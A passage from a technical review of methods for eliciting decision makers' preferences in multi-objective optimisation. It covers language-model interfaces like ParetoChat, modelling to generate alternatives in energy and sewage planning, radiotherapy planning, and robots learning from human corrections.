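Suppose the manager prefers 36 minutes to 34, 36 to 39 and 34 to 39. To test a threshold, the program gives each comparison +1 if only the preferred plan is above it, −1 if only the rejected plan is above it and 0 if both are on the same side. It then averages these numbers and ignores the sign. A threshold of 35 minutes gives +1, 0 and −1, which average to zero. A threshold of 37.5 gives 0, −1 and −1, for a score of two-thirds, so the program splits there first. It sets aside the two comparisons explained by that split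 and uses the remaining one to split again at 35. The best range is then 35 to 37.5 minutes.

An evolutionary algorithm searches for more solutions, prioritising those that no other solution dominates and then those in the best range. To choose the next pair to ask about, the program favours pairs whose better member has a high expected value. It adds a bonus for pairs within the best range if comparing them could change how the tree divides that range.

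Quadt and colleagues tested this using formulas in place of people. On problems with three to five objectives, their method's best solution was significantly better than that of an earlier tree-based method in 213 of 240 cases. Against a method with a less readable preference model, it won 148 comparisons and lost 28. But the best solution from each of the three methods tended to be worse than the best from the same kind of evolutionary algorithm run without preferences. With five objectives, the new method's best solution scored 22 per cent worse than that algorithm's, and the other two scored 109 and 184 per cent worse. Focusing early on a promising region can exclude the solution the person would have liked most. An unguided search keeps that solution, but the person then has to find it among all the others.

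A tree is useful for correction because the decision maker can read it and object. In a car-design example, 12 answers produced a tree whose best range had little intrusion into the cabin, low deceleration and a weight of at least 1,676 kg. Quadt and colleagues explain that the range has a minimum weight, even though weight was an objective to minimise, because a heavier car does better on the crash measures. The minimum looks like a mistake, so a decision maker would have to understand the reason for it before deciding whether to correct the tree. No real decision makers took part in the study.

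### Requests in plain language

Even a readable method expects the person to answer in its own format. ParetoChat, which Ceyhan developed at the food-delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, uses language models to translate ordinary requests into scalarisations. The loop works as follows:

1. A language model decides whether the person's message is a request for a new solution, feedback on the last one or a request for a summary.
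2. If the person wants a new solution, another model reads the request along with the list of objectives, the scalarisations the solver supports and the history of the session. It returns a scalarisation with its weights, targets, priorities or bounds.
3. An ordinary solver runs it. If the result repeats an earlier solution, the system adjusts the scalarisation, up to a maximum of three attempts.
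4. A third model presents the objective values and explains how the system translated the request.

In a session on the delivery plans, the user first asked for a balance between the two objectives, and the system set equal weights and found the 36-minute plan. The user then asked for something around 30 minutes, the only number they gave in the session. The system used a reference point and returned the 34-minute plan at €25,000. The user said the cost had risen too much and asked for something in between, so the system limited the search to the region between the two plans and found the 35-minute plan at €14,000.

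To test the system on harder problems, Ceyhan had a language model play the decision maker. The model could request a score for each solution it was shown, but had no access to the value function that produced the scores. Ceyhan compared the system with the reference-point and NIMBUS programs in DESDEO, an open-source package, on knapsack problems (choosing items under a weight limit) and set partitioning problems (covering every element exactly once). The table gives averages over 30 runs with a linear value function. The gap is zero for the best solution on the Pareto front and 100 per cent for the worst.

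| Problem | NIMBUS | Reference point | ParetoChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack, 2 objectives | 14.0 solutions viewed, 1.0% gap | 13.3 viewed, 2.8% gap | 5.3 viewed, 0.8% gap |
| Knapsack, 3 objectives | 17.8 viewed, 6.4% gap | 18.1 viewed, 1.6% gap | 6.1 viewed, 4.2% gap |
| Knapsack, 4 objectives | 14.8 viewed, 6.2% gap | 19.5 viewed, 1.6% gap | 5.6 viewed, 6.5% gap |
| Set partitioning, 2 objectives | 10.5 viewed, 0.3% gap | 9.5 viewed, 0.4% gap | 5.6 viewed, 0.4% gap |

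ParetoChat's users would have far fewer solutions to look at, partly because it is designed to return one solution per request. The other programs can return several, and the number of requests was similar. ParetoChat was also slower, taking about four or five minutes of computing per session, compared with roughly half a minute for the others on the knapsack problems.

With a curved value function, which penalises large shortfalls more heavily, ParetoChat had the largest gap on every type of problem. One possible reason is that a linear value function always has a best solution that some weighted sum can find, while a curved one may have its best solution in a dent in the Pareto front, where no weighted sum can find it. When Ceyhan told the artificial decision maker to continue for at least 15 rounds on the three-objective problems with linear values, it found the best solution in 9 of 30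 runs instead of 1.

These results may flatter the translation step, because the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both wrote the requests and interpreted them. Ceyhan's second test used real requests on historical data from Just Eat Takeaway, whose dispatch software accepts only weighted sums and lexicographic priorities. (Lexicographic means minimising the most important objective first, then using the next one to choose among the ties.) In one city, with 449 orders and 284 couriers, the user wanted the lowest possible delivery delay:

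| Request | Translation | Delivery delay (min) | Pickup duration (min) | Pickup delay (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise delivery delay | Weight of 0.8 on delivery delay, 0.1 on each of the others | 288 | 633 | 4 |
| Reduce it further; what is the minimum? | Same weights | 288 | 633 | 4 |
| Same request again | Weight of 0.9, with 0.05 on each of the others | 285 | 668 | 4 |
| Use the lexicographic method | Delivery delay first, then pickup duration, then pickup delay | 285 | 668 | 10 |

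The first three translations are wrong, since a weight of 0.8 or 0.9 still lets the solver accept some delivery delay to improve other objectives. The last translation is right, but its plan is dominated by the previous one because the dispatch software doesn't guarantee an optimal solution. In the other city, the request to minimise delivery delay had been translated into a lexicographic ordering on the first attempt, so the user could not rely on the same words having the same effect.

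Ceyhan's safeguard is to show the parameters so that people can correct them. That worked here only because the user knew to ask for the lexicographic method by name. Someone who didn't know the term might have assumed that 288 minutes was the minimum.

### Turning comments into comparisons

In ParetoChat, the language model chooses the scalarisation directly. *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the language model a smaller role, for problems in which each trial takes a lot of time or money. *LILO* uses Bayesian optimisation, in which a statistical model predicts the value of untried settings and estimates its own uncertainty, and the method uses both to choose what to try next.

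After each batch of trials, the language model puts questions to the decision maker, who answers in free text. It then goes through pairs of past outcomes and uses everything the person has said to label which one they would prefer. The statistical model, a Gaussian process, treats these labels as noisy. It takes the probability that the person prefers outcome y to outcome y′ to be

Φ((g(y) − g(y′)) ÷ (√2 λ)),

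where g is the person's unknown utility, λ is the amount of noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A mislabelled pair therefore shifts the estimate without settling it.

A single comment such as "speed matters only until it reaches this level" can label dozens of pairs. Across ten test environments, one message per round could match or beat 8 to 16 pairwise comparisons. Early on, LILO also did better than a version of Bayesian optimisation that received exact utility scores, because those scores covered only a couple of outcomes per round. This advantage faded as trials accumulated.

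The decision maker was again a language model, given a written description of the utility function it was supposed to hold. Real people don't have such a description, and they can forget objectives that matter to them, as Bond and colleagues' students did, so a human's comments might lead to fewer correctly labelled pairs. Kobalczyk and colleagues say studies with human decision makers are still needed.

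### When the solver optimises something else

In radiotherapy, unlike in the earlier cases, the scores don't quite mean what the decision maker takes them to mean. A planning program chooses how to deliver radiation so that the tumour gets enough and the organs around it get as little as possible. According to *Trading robustness* (2025), planners traditionally combined these goals in a weighted sum, and clinics have since adopted more sophisticated multi-criteria methods.

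Phillips and Holdsworth (*When is Better Best?*, 2018) distinguish a criterion, which matters to the clinical decision but may be hard to write mathematically, from an objective, which a solver can use. They also separate the objectives used in the optimisation from those people use to rank the finished plans. The two sets differed in each of seven published comparisons of two radiation techniques. In one breast cancer study, for example, the solver had objectives for the target, the heart and the nearby lung, but the researchers also judged the plans by the dose to the other breast, where radiation might cause a second cancer.

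Phillips and Holdsworth conclude that a plan on the solver's Pareto front is probably not on the front defined by the ranking objectives. The best plan for the patient may therefore be dominated on the solver's scores, in which case no adjustment of the weights will reach it.

Sometimes the solver optimises a substitute for the clinical measure because the measure itself is awkward to optimise. *ALMo* (Chen, Dullerud and colleagues, 2026) studies brachytherapy for cervical cancer, in which doctors place radiation sources in or next to the tumour. Clinicians judge the risk to the bladder by the dose to its most exposed two cubic centimetres. Measures like this are often non-convex, so a solver that improves a plan step by step can get stuck at one that is only locally best. ALMo instead optimises a convex approximation calculated from the highest doses.

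Clinicians steer the program in units they already use, setting an aim for each organ, such as 513 centigrays for the bladder, and a strict limit, such as 601. The program gives a dose at the limit a utility of 0 and a dose at the aim a utility of 1. Improving on the aim adds less and less utility, and exceeding the limit rules the plan out. The program then offers a small set of plans chosen so that at least one should be good whatever the clinician's priorities turn out to be.

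ALMo also accounts for hot spots, small areas near the tumour that can receive twice the prescribed dose and injure healthy tissue. Earlier optimisers often left this criterion out. Adding it to a standard model creates so many weight combinations that the model is too slow to use while a patient is under anaesthetic. Chen and colleagues instead define the vulnerable regions automatically and limit the dose to each. In 25 past cases, planning took about 17 minutes on average instead of the usual half hour or more, and 65 per cent of the cases had better dose measures than the manual plans. In two-thirds of the cases, clinicians could assess the plan from the system's displays alone.

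*RadOncGym* (Miao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the solver's objective leaves out the clinical criteria. The solver tries to match a dose pattern predicted by an AI model, using 12 adjustable weights. The program checks ten criteria only afterwards, such as a maximum of 45 grays to the most exposed part of the spinal cord. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, makes corrections by changing the weights between solves. In each case it had up to 16 rounds, each with a quick estimate of how its new weights would perform, and it could run the full solver in only three of them. It reduced the average violation of the criteria by 0.61 grays compared with equal weights, while the best conventional tuning method reduced it by 0.24 under the same limits. When the limits were loosened, one conventional method achieved a reduction of 0.48 (64 rounds, still with three full solves)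 and another achieved 0.65 (16 rounds, all with full solves).

The agent did almost as well, at 0.59, when it saw only the average violation and not which organs were over their limits. So a corrector may need very little information if a good summary of the criteria already exists. But this average was calculated from ten criteria that experts had written down, so it would not have changed if a plan had some other fault.

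### Concerns that are not on the list

ParetoChat has the same limit. Ceyhan says it assumes the configured objectives capture what matters to the decision and doesn't systematically detect hidden criteria. It also doesn't let users add constraints, which keeps it compatible with many solvers. Ceyhan cites a 2024 method by Ghiani, Solazzo and Elia that lets a user's feedback change the objectives and constraints.

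Suppose a manager complains that a plan sends the same cyclists up the steepest hill all evening. ParetoChat's language model can respond only by rebalancing pickup duration, delivery delay and pickup delay, and it is instructed to make a reasonable assumption when a request is ambiguous. It might put more weight on pickup duration and return a plan with shorter trips up the same hill. The explanation would not mention hills, and the manager would have to take the complaint to whoever maintains the model.

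## Searching near the optimum for criteria the model leaves out

Four of the 14 plans in Ceyhan's delivery example were dominated. One of them might have kept the cyclists off the hill, but the manager could not have found it with reference points or NIMBUS, which produce only plans on the Pareto front.

Brill (1979), in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning*, treated this as a general weakness of planning models. If a model omits something important, the best plan may be among the dominated plans, in the "inferior region", so a more detailed map of the Pareto front won't reveal it. Brill wanted planners to use optimisers to generate alternatives that people could evaluate and develop, rather than to find "the answer".

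### When other plans dominate the best one

Suppose a region is choosing among four plans for its electricity supply. Its model includes cost and emissions, both of which should be low, but leaves out local acceptance, which is scored from 0 to 10. True utility is five times acceptance, minus cost, minus emissions.

| Plan | Cost | Emissions | Acceptance | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 100 | 40 | 2 | −130 |
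| P2 | 104 | 35 | 3 | −124 |
| P3 | 108 | 42 | 9 | −105 |
| P4 | 125 | 30 | 3 | −140 |

P3 is the best plan, but P1 and P2 dominate it on the criteria in the model, so the Pareto front consists of P1, P2 and P4. Even a decision maker who makes the best choice from that front will pick P2 and end up 19 points worse off than with P3.

Now suppose the planners consider any plan whose cost and emissions are each no more than 10 per cent above P1's. The limits are 110 and 44, so P3 qualifies but P4 doesn't, even though P4 is on the front.

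P3 qualifies only if the planners measure the margin from P1. If they measure it from P2, the limit on emissions is 38.5 and P3 is excluded. If they measure it from the best value of each measure separately (100 for cost, 30 for emissions), no plan qualifies. The planners also have to show people what P3 would build and where, because people can't tell from the two scores alone that the neighbours would accept it.

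With four plans, the planners could show all of them. A real model can have many more plans within the margin than anyone could look at, so the planners need a way to pick a few.

### Hop, Skip and Jump

Modelling to generate alternatives means using an optimiser to produce a small set of plans that all score well but involve very different decisions. This might expose an omitted criterion because, as Brill, Chang and Hopkins (1982) explain in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, many plans can have nearly the same scores while differing drastically in what they would build, and some may be much better on issues outside the model. Those issues may be qualitative or unknown, or decision makers may not have revealed them. A better questionnaire may not uncover issues that decision makers keep to themselves, but a mayor who won't say in public which district must not get the sewage works can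 still turn down a plan that puts it there.

Their method is called Hop, Skip and Jump. Chang, Brill and Hopkins (1981), in *Methods for Generating Alternative Solutions to Water Resources Planning Problems*, set it out for a linear program that minimises cost:

1. Find the cheapest plan by minimising cx subject to Ax = b. Here x lists the decisions, such as the capacity to build at each site, c lists their unit costs, and A and b describe the constraints. Call the lowest cost C*.
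2. Choose an acceptable increase in cost, a, and set a cost limit T = C* + a.
3. Let K be the set of decisions that are not zero in the first plan. Minimise Σₖ xₖ over all k in K, subject to cx ≤ T and the original constraints.
4. Add the new plan's nonzero decisions to K and solve again. Continue until the solver finds no new plans or there are enough of them.

Cost has changed from an objective into a limit, and the new objective pushes the solver away from whatever the earlier plans used.

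Suppose a county must treat 100 units of sewage and has six possible sites, each with room for 50. Treatment costs 10 per unit at sites A and B, 10.5 at C and D, and 11 at E and F. The cheapest plan fills A and B and costs 1,000. With a 5 per cent margin, the limit is 1,050. Minimising the amount treated at A and B then fills C and D, which costs exactly 1,050. In the next round, the solver minimises the total at A, B, C and D. Each unit it moves from A or B to E or F adds 1 to the cost, so it can move only 50 units and the other 50 stay at A and B. A 10 per cent margin would let it move all 100 to E and F. Once every site has appeared in some plan, the sum being minimised is always 100, so it can no longer guide the solver to a new plan.

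If the model has several objectives, each can have its own limit, as cost and emissions do in the four-plan example. The search then covers dominated plans as well as those on the front. Brill, Chang and Hopkins applied this method to a land-use model from a regional planning commission and found plans that met the targets but had very different patterns of land use.

Chang and colleagues used Hop, Skip and Jump on a wastewater problem with margins of 5 and 10 per cent, and got three alternatives each time. They also tried a random method, which picks a set of decisions at random and maximises their sum within the cost limit, and got ten. They argue for randomness because it can turn up plans nobody expected.

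Someone still has to decide what counts as a different alternative. In the wastewater problem, some variables record whether a site has a plant and others record how large the plant is. Adding them together requires weighting location against size, and Chang and colleagues thought the weights would be difficult to set before anyone had seen the alternatives. They suggested measuring difference with one kind of variable at a time.

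The approach assumes that people choose better from a varied set. Brill, Flach and colleagues (1990), in *MGA*, report experimental evidence that the person and the computer together perform better when the person sees a few different alternatives than when the alternatives are much alike. Sensitivity analysis, which solves the same model again with slightly different inputs, can easily produce similar alternatives. The result fits Bond and colleagues' finding that people recognise many objectives they fail to list, since a varied set should give them more to recognise. But the evidence is for small sets, and people may not cope as well with several hundred alternatives.

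### How far Britain strayed from the cheapest plan

Searching near the optimum helps only if the plans people want are near it. *Does cost optimization approximate the real-world energy transition?* (Trutnevyte, 2016) checked this for the United Kingdom's electricity system between 1990 and 2014. Trutnevyte used the D-EXPANSE model to find the cheapest way to meet demand in that period, using historical data on costs and demand where available, and then calculated the real system's cost at the same prices.

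The real system cost 16 per cent more than the cheapest one at a discount rate of 3.5 per cent, and 12 per cent more at a rate of 8 per cent. Trutnevyte then varied the costs, demand and technology data in 500 runs for each discount rate, and the gap ranged from 9 to 23 per cent. The gap had been about 5 per cent in 2004.

The main difference from the model was that Britain built many more gas plants in the 1990s, and less coal and nuclear power. This was partly because the government, which had privatised the industry, wanted new companies to compete with the dominant coal generators, a goal the model didn't contain. The regulator let regional electricity companies pass the cost of power from new gas plants on to customers, despite evidence that the new plants could be more expensive than the ones they replaced. After 2005, climate policy brought in renewable sources that the model left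 out because they cost more.

Judged on cost alone, these decisions look like mistakes, much as P3 does. But the gap doesn't only reflect what the British were willing to pay for other goals. The model had perfect foresight, which real investors lacked. It avoided some gas plants because gas prices would rise after 2000, and it built less at the end because demand would fall after 2008. It also left out the costs of air pollution and nuclear waste, which made its mix of coal and nuclear look cheaper than it was.

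Trutnevyte also generated 500 near-optimal scenarios for each discount rate, with costs up to 23 per cent above the minimum at the lower rate and 17 per cent at the higher. Coal, gas, oil, nuclear power and imports could each differ by 10 to 40 gigawatts between scenarios, and a few scenarios included onshore or offshore wind. In the runs with varied inputs, the range of near-optimal scenarios included the real system's total cost, investment and emissions, while the range of cheapest scenarios did not. This supports near-optimal search less than it seems to, because Trutnevyte had set the cost limits at the largest gaps between the real system and the optimum, so the real system's total cost was bound to fall within them.

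It is also much easier to find a range of scenarios that contains the real system than to find one that matches it. Trutnevyte says that one of the sampled scenarios would match what happened only by "sheer luck", and recommends using the scenarios to find limits, such as the least and the most nuclear power that an affordable system could have. People can use these limits to correct a plan. If a town objects to a nuclear plant, the planners can tell it whether any plan within the margin avoids one.

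Even a much smaller margin can add variety. Trutnevyte describes a study in which Hara chose a mix of vehicles to minimise cost and carbon emissions. Solutions with costs or emissions up to 0.5 per cent above the Pareto front were more diverse than those on it.

### Choosing the margin

Nobody has good evidence for how wide the margin should be. Earlier energy studies had allowed 10 to 30 per cent of extra cost, but the only evidence Trutnevyte found for any particular figure came from interviews in Switzerland, where stakeholders said they would accept a system that cost 30 per cent more if it achieved other goals, such as energy independence. Trutnevyte recognises that people may accept a higher cost in an interview than when they pay the bill. Later work has relied on the figure with less caution. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (Bergup, Finke and colleagues, 2026) cites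 Trutnevyte for the statement that up to 30 per cent is "generally accepted".

A little algebra gives an upper limit. Let s(x) be the measured cost of plan x, and let v(x) be the value of everything the model omits, in the same units. True utility is then v(x) − s(x). If b is the truly best plan and m is the plan with the lowest measured cost, b must be at least as good as m, so

s(b) − s(m) ≤ v(b) − v(m).

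The margin never has to be wider than the most that the omitted criteria could be worth. In the four-plan example, P2 has the lowest sum of cost and emissions, at 139, and its acceptance of 3 is worth 15. Full acceptance would be worth 50, which is 35 more, so no plan with a sum above 174 (139 + 35) can be the best. P3's sum is 150, well within that limit.

Planners can ask the decision maker how much extra they would pay, at most, for a plan that was perfect in every way the model ignores. This is easier to answer than a request to list every omitted criterion and price each one. But someone who has forgotten an important criterion may name too low a figure, and an honest answer may be so high that the margin it sets contains a vast number of plans.

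### Using favourites to guide a second search

The more plans there are within the margin, the more it matters which differences the optimiser looks for. It could return a hundred designs with different mixes of batteries when people object only to the location of the wind farms. Lombardi and Pfenninger (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop MGA to generate energy system design options matching stakeholder needs*, point out that modellers have to choose what to vary without knowing which trade-offs matter in practice. They therefore generate a first set of designs, ask people for their favourites and search again for designs with similar features.

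The first set comes from an algorithm called SPORES. Like Hop, Skip and Jump, it turns cost into a limit and penalises whatever earlier designs used, but it treats the same technology in two places as two separate decisions. It minimises

a Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼxᵢⱼ ± b Σⱼ xₖⱼ, subject to cost ≤ (1 + s) × lowest cost.

Here xᵢⱼ is the capacity of technology i at location j, and s is the margin. The weight wᵢⱼ grows when a new design uses that technology at that location. One version adds 100 to the weight whenever the capacity exceeds a small threshold. Another adds the share of the site's potential that the design used, so a site with a few turbines gets a smaller penalty than a full one. With the second sum, the modeller can push the capacity of one technology, k, as low as possible by using a plus sign or as high as possible by using a minus sign.

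Lombardi and Pfenninger applied this to a model of a carbon-neutral Portugal in 2050, which can place wind and solar power in 18 regions. They allowed designs to cost up to 10 per cent more than the cheapest design. They generated 80 designs by searching for variety alone and another 180 by pushing each of nine features up and then down, with ten designs each time. The features included offshore wind, rooftop solar panels and electrolysers, which make hydrogen.

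People would then browse the 260 designs and pick favourites without having to explain their choices. For each favourite, the program compares the capacity of every key technology with its average across all the designs. It treats anything more than 15 per cent above the average as desired and anything more than 15 per cent below as undesired. The second search has the same cost limit and minimises

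a Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼxᵢⱼ + b × (undesired capacity) − c × (desired capacity).

This pushes several technologies at once while still looking for variety. The program runs six searches, one for each of the five most popular designs and one that combines all their features except those that contradict each other. Each search produces 45 designs, so the second set has 270.

Lombardi and Pfenninger ran the experiment without stakeholders. They assumed five preferences: few energy imports, no heavy concentration of onshore wind in one region, little new infrastructure, little need for central planning and little hydrogen. For each preference, they picked one design at random from the best-scoring tenth of the 260 to represent a stakeholder's favourite.

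The program translated the low-hydrogen favourite into few electrolysers, many solar farms and a larger electricity grid. Lombardi and Pfenninger see the solar farms and larger grid as useful complements that would have been hard to guess from the preference. Both features could also be accidents of the one design drawn at random, and the method provides no way to tell. If they are accidents, the second search will produce designs with many solar farms even though nobody asked for them.

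To look for compromises, they scored every design on all five preferences with equal weights. About 1 per cent of the original designs (roughly three) came within 25 per cent of the best score, compared with about 18 per cent (nearly 50) after the second search. Even the original compromise that best spread out onshore wind had most of the capacity in two regions. The equivalent design from the second search spread the wind farms much more evenly and did about as well on the other preferences.

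In the second search, designs with little hydrogen or little central planning became much more common, but designs with little new infrastructure became rarer. This is because the search pushes capacities to extremes, which tends to mean building more. When Lombardi and Pfenninger lowered the threshold from 15 to 10 per cent, the program flagged more features for each favourite and pushed each less hard. Designs with little new infrastructure became more common again, though still rarer than they were originally, and fewer designs avoided central planning. Lombardi and Pfenninger could not tie the threshold to any objective measure, so they recommend calibrating it in advance with a synthetic experiment like theirs.

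Synthetic preferences provided a known answer to check the results against, which real people can't supply. They also made the task easier. The experiment used the same five preferences to pick the favourites and to evaluate the final designs, and each preference had a formula based on quantities already in the model, such as electrolyser capacity. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover criteria the model could have measured. It provides little evidence about a criterion such as whether residents trust the developer, which might be unrelated to any quantity in the model. The method also depends on the first set of designs. If all 260 do badly on something people care about, picking favourites among them won't steer the second search towards designs that do better on it.

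Lombardi and Pfenninger call for a trial with real stakeholders. They add that having more compromises to choose from doesn't guarantee that people will agree on one.

### Asking people what matters before the search

Bergup and colleagues did involve real people in their study of how Ruhr University Bochum, in Germany, could supply its campus with carbon-free energy by 2045. Before generating any plans, they interviewed 16 people about objectives. The interviewees included managers, students, staff, a climate group and the state agency that owns the buildings. The interviewers combined open brainstorming with a master list of objectives, as in Bond and colleagues' studies. The interviews led to 11 measures, ranging from operating costs to the number of lorries needed to deliver fuel.

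These measures determined what the optimiser varied. For most of them, Bergup and colleagues put the technologies that raise the measure most in one group and those that raise it least in another. The solver pushed each group up or down within margins of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 30 per cent. For instance, only pellet boilers and a biowaste plant need lorries, so varying those two together produces campuses with a lot of traffic or almost none. The diversity of energy sources depends on the whole mix, so the search could not target it directly and the researchers only scored it afterwards.

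Bergup and colleagues also changed the formulation of Hop, Skip and Jump so that the solver doesn't waste money when a cheaper plan would avoid the first plan's sites equally well. In the sewage example with a 10 per cent margin, the second plan has to avoid sites A and B. Filling C and D does this for 1,050 and filling E and F does it for 1,100, but the basic method can return either plan.

They compared their groups with the usual practice of varying one technology at a time. The new groups produced a wider range of outcomes on four measures: investment, staffing, technical difficulty and the use of campus land. On most other measures, the usual method covered nearly the whole range. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of asking stakeholders, because for all four measures the new groups varied the capacity of equipment, while the usual method varied only the energy the equipment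 generated. Varying capacity one technology at a time might have achieved some of the same gain.

The solutions can also vary without differing much in what people care about, because the solver changes whichever technology in a group is cheapest to change, even if another would have more effect. Bergup and colleagues warn that this is most likely when the margin is small.

The search produced 691 alternatives, including the cheapest, far more than the few that Brill and colleagues recommended. Bergup and colleagues note that participants in an earlier study by Esser and others had found such a large set hard to interpret. They therefore interviewed 12 of their original participants again, two of whom answered jointly, instead of asking anyone to read through the set. They asked how much each measure mattered and how far a good result on one could make up for a bad result on another. A formula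 then ranked all 691 alternatives for each of the 11 resulting sets of preferences.

The cheapest alternative ranked between about 50th and 200th, and was in the top tenth for only three of the 11 stakeholders. Many alternatives had similar values, so a rank of 200 may not mean a large loss. Still, this is better evidence than the Portuguese experiment provides that people would pay more for things a cost model leaves out.

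No design was in every stakeholder's top tenth, but the stakeholders agreed on parts of the plan. Every design in any top tenth ran a deep geothermal plant at full capacity, despite its high investment cost, and made full use of waste heat from the university's data centre. The stakeholders disagreed about whether the remaining heat should come from electric heat pumps or biomass. Two who cared a lot about price swings wanted to depend less on electricity and didn't mind the land that biomass needs. A planner could therefore settle the geothermal plant early and use the meetings to discuss the choice between heat pumps and biomass. Bergup and colleagues suggest a joint workshop for such conflicts.

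A workshop would also let people object to an actual plan. The rankings came from a formula with 11 measures, so they could not reflect anything else. Several stakeholders had told the researchers that a reliable energy supply was important, but the model didn't represent reliability. A design could therefore rank first for someone who would reject it after learning how often the heating might fail.

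## Learning an omitted criterion from human rankings and corrections

A stakeholder who rejects the campus design that a formula ranks first may care about something the formula leaves out, or may have made a mistake. The same two explanations are possible whenever a decision maker keeps preferring dominated solutions. Only a missing criterion is a reason to change the objective.

When a person ranks a lower-scoring solution above a higher-scoring one, they may have made a mistake or applied a criterion the reward omits. A series of such choices might show which, because solutions preferred for the same reason have something in common, while mistakes tend to be scattered. A program can look for the common feature if it has some idea of what that feature might be.

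### Testing a ranking against a list of candidates

Shavarani and colleagues start with a list of potential objectives, each with its own formula, of which the optimiser uses only some. After 200 rounds of evolutionary search, the program shows the decision maker five solutions, with their values on every potential objective, and asks for a ranking from best to worst. It then tests each potential objective separately against the ranking by calculating

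F = (n − 2) × r² ÷ (1 − r²),

where n is the number of ranked solutions and r is the correlation between their ranks and their values on that objective. (This is the standard formula. The paper prints it without the squares.) A large F gives a small p-value, which is the chance of seeing a correlation at least that strong if the objective had nothing to do with the ranking.

Suppose the delivery manager whose cyclists keep climbing the steepest hill ranks five invented plans, and that metres climbed is on the list but switched off:

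| Manager's rank | Delivery time (minutes) | Cost (€) | Climb per courier (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 9,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 35 | 14,000 | 120 |
| 3 | 38 | 6,000 | 180 |
| 4 | 36 | 9,000 | 200 |
| 5 | 37 | 8,000 | 250 |

Each of the bottom three plans dominates the manager's favourite on time and cost. But climb has a correlation of 0.99 with the ranking (F = 120, p = 0.002). The p-values for cost and time are 0.53 and 0.85, so the program switches climb on.

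One version of the method fixes the number of active objectives, so switching climb on means switching another objective off. The other version keeps every objective whose p-value is below a threshold, and always at least two. With a threshold of 0.2, it would keep climb and cost and drop delivery time. The manager presumably still cares about delivery time, but five plans are too few to show it. The program pools all the rankings it collects, so it might restore delivery time later. The program also trains a model to predict the person's preferences from the active objectives, uses it to guide another 30 rounds of search, and then asks for a new ranking.

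Shavarani and colleagues tried this on standard test problems with 4, 10 or 20 potential objectives. Formulas played the decision makers, and each formula depended on only two of the objectives. The fixed-number version is the real test of finding a hidden objective, because it starts with some objectives switched off. Its results were mixed:

- On the problem called DTLZ1, which has many false optima, detection barely helped with 4 or 20 objectives. With 10 it did almost as well as a search that knew the true formula from the start, except with one of the four simulated decision makers.
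- On DTLZ2, it helped with 10 and 20 objectives for two of the four.
- On DTLZ7, whose Pareto front is in separate pieces, the improvement was slight.
- On a family of problems with adjustable ruggedness, it made no significant difference to the final solution.

The other version starts with every objective active, so nothing is hidden and its job is to discard what the person doesn't care about. It was good at this. In one run with 20 objectives, the number of calculations after the first ranking fell from 600,000 to 45,000, and the share spent on relevant objectives rose from 10 to 67 per cent. (Shavarani and colleagues elsewhere put the largest saving at 80 per cent, which doesn't fit this example.)

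The test leads the program to switch off a relevant objective once the search has done well on it. By then, all the solutions shown have similar values for that objective, so its correlation with the ranking drops towards zero. By the sixth ranking in one set of runs, the program was reactivating nearly every objective. Always including the previous favourite among the five solutions reduces the problem. More generally, a ranking can reveal a criterion only if the solutions differ on it, which is another reason to show people a varied set.

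The experiments reveal little about the effect of human mistakes, because the simulated decision makers applied their formulas exactly. With a threshold of 0.2, a person who ranked at random would still activate about four of 20 listed objectives. The test also checks only for straight-line relationships, so it could miss a manager's preference for some climbing but not too much. If climb were not on the list, the program would find either nothing or a listed objective that happens to rise and fall with it.

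### When a robot has no feature for the complaint

People can correct a robot arm by pushing it. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studies an arm that carries a cup of coffee to a table. The arm chooses the path x with the lowest cost, θ·Φ(x), where Φ is a list of features, such as the path's total distance from the table, and θ is a list of weights that the robot has to learn.

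When someone pushes the arm, the program works out how the path would change if the push were spread smoothly along it. It then compares the features of the new path, x_D, with those of the planned one, x_R:

new θ = θ − α(Φ(x_D) − Φ(x_R)).

If a downward push reduces the total distance from the table by 3, and the learning rate α is 0.1, the weight on that distance rises by 0.3. The arm then stays lower for the rest of the task without further pushes.

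Suppose the person twists the robot's hand to keep the cup upright, but the robot has no feature for the cup's angle. The twist will probably also move the hand slightly up or down. The rule treats that movement as deliberate and changes the weight on distance from the table. In Bobu and colleagues' example, this made the arm oscillate. The person then has to undo a change they didn't intend.

Their remedy is to check whether each push makes sense as a way to change the features the robot knows. Let u be the push and u* the gentlest push that would have changed those features by the same amount. The program calculates

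β = k ÷ 2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²),

where k is the number of directions in which the person can push and λ is the assumed cost of effort. If someone pushes with a force of 10 when 9.5 would have done, the difference in squares is 9.75. If a force of 2 would have done, it is 96, and β is about a tenth as large. A low β means that the person worked hard for very little, at least as far as the robot's features show, so they were probably trying to change something else. The program converts β into the probability that its features explain the push, using earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew, and scales down the change in θ accordingly.

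Bobu and colleagues compared this method with the ordinary rule in a study with 12 people. When participants corrected the cup's height, which the robot had a feature for, the two methods did equally well. When they corrected its angle, which the robot had no feature for, the robot ended significantly closer to the desired behaviour with the new method. Participants also reported less need to undo their corrections. But they didn't rate the robot significantly higher on completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This is unsurprising, because the method can only ignore a push that the robot's features don't explain.

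The program can also fail to detect that a feature is missing. In another test, 12 people guided the arm along a whole path while keeping the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot again had no feature for. From one starting position, some of their paths also happened to avoid a laptop, which the robot did have a feature for. From one such path, the program inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Paths that avoided the person but ignored the laptop correctly gave low confidence. Bobu and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as robots get richer sets of features, because almost any single correction will then fit some existing feature. They think only a lot of varied human input can solve it.

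A push can also look wrong because it is only part of a larger correction. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries towards a wet patch on a table. The person can push only one arm at a time, and pushing one arm away from the wet patch squeezes the bag. A robot that learns from that push alone will infer that the person wants the groceries squashed.

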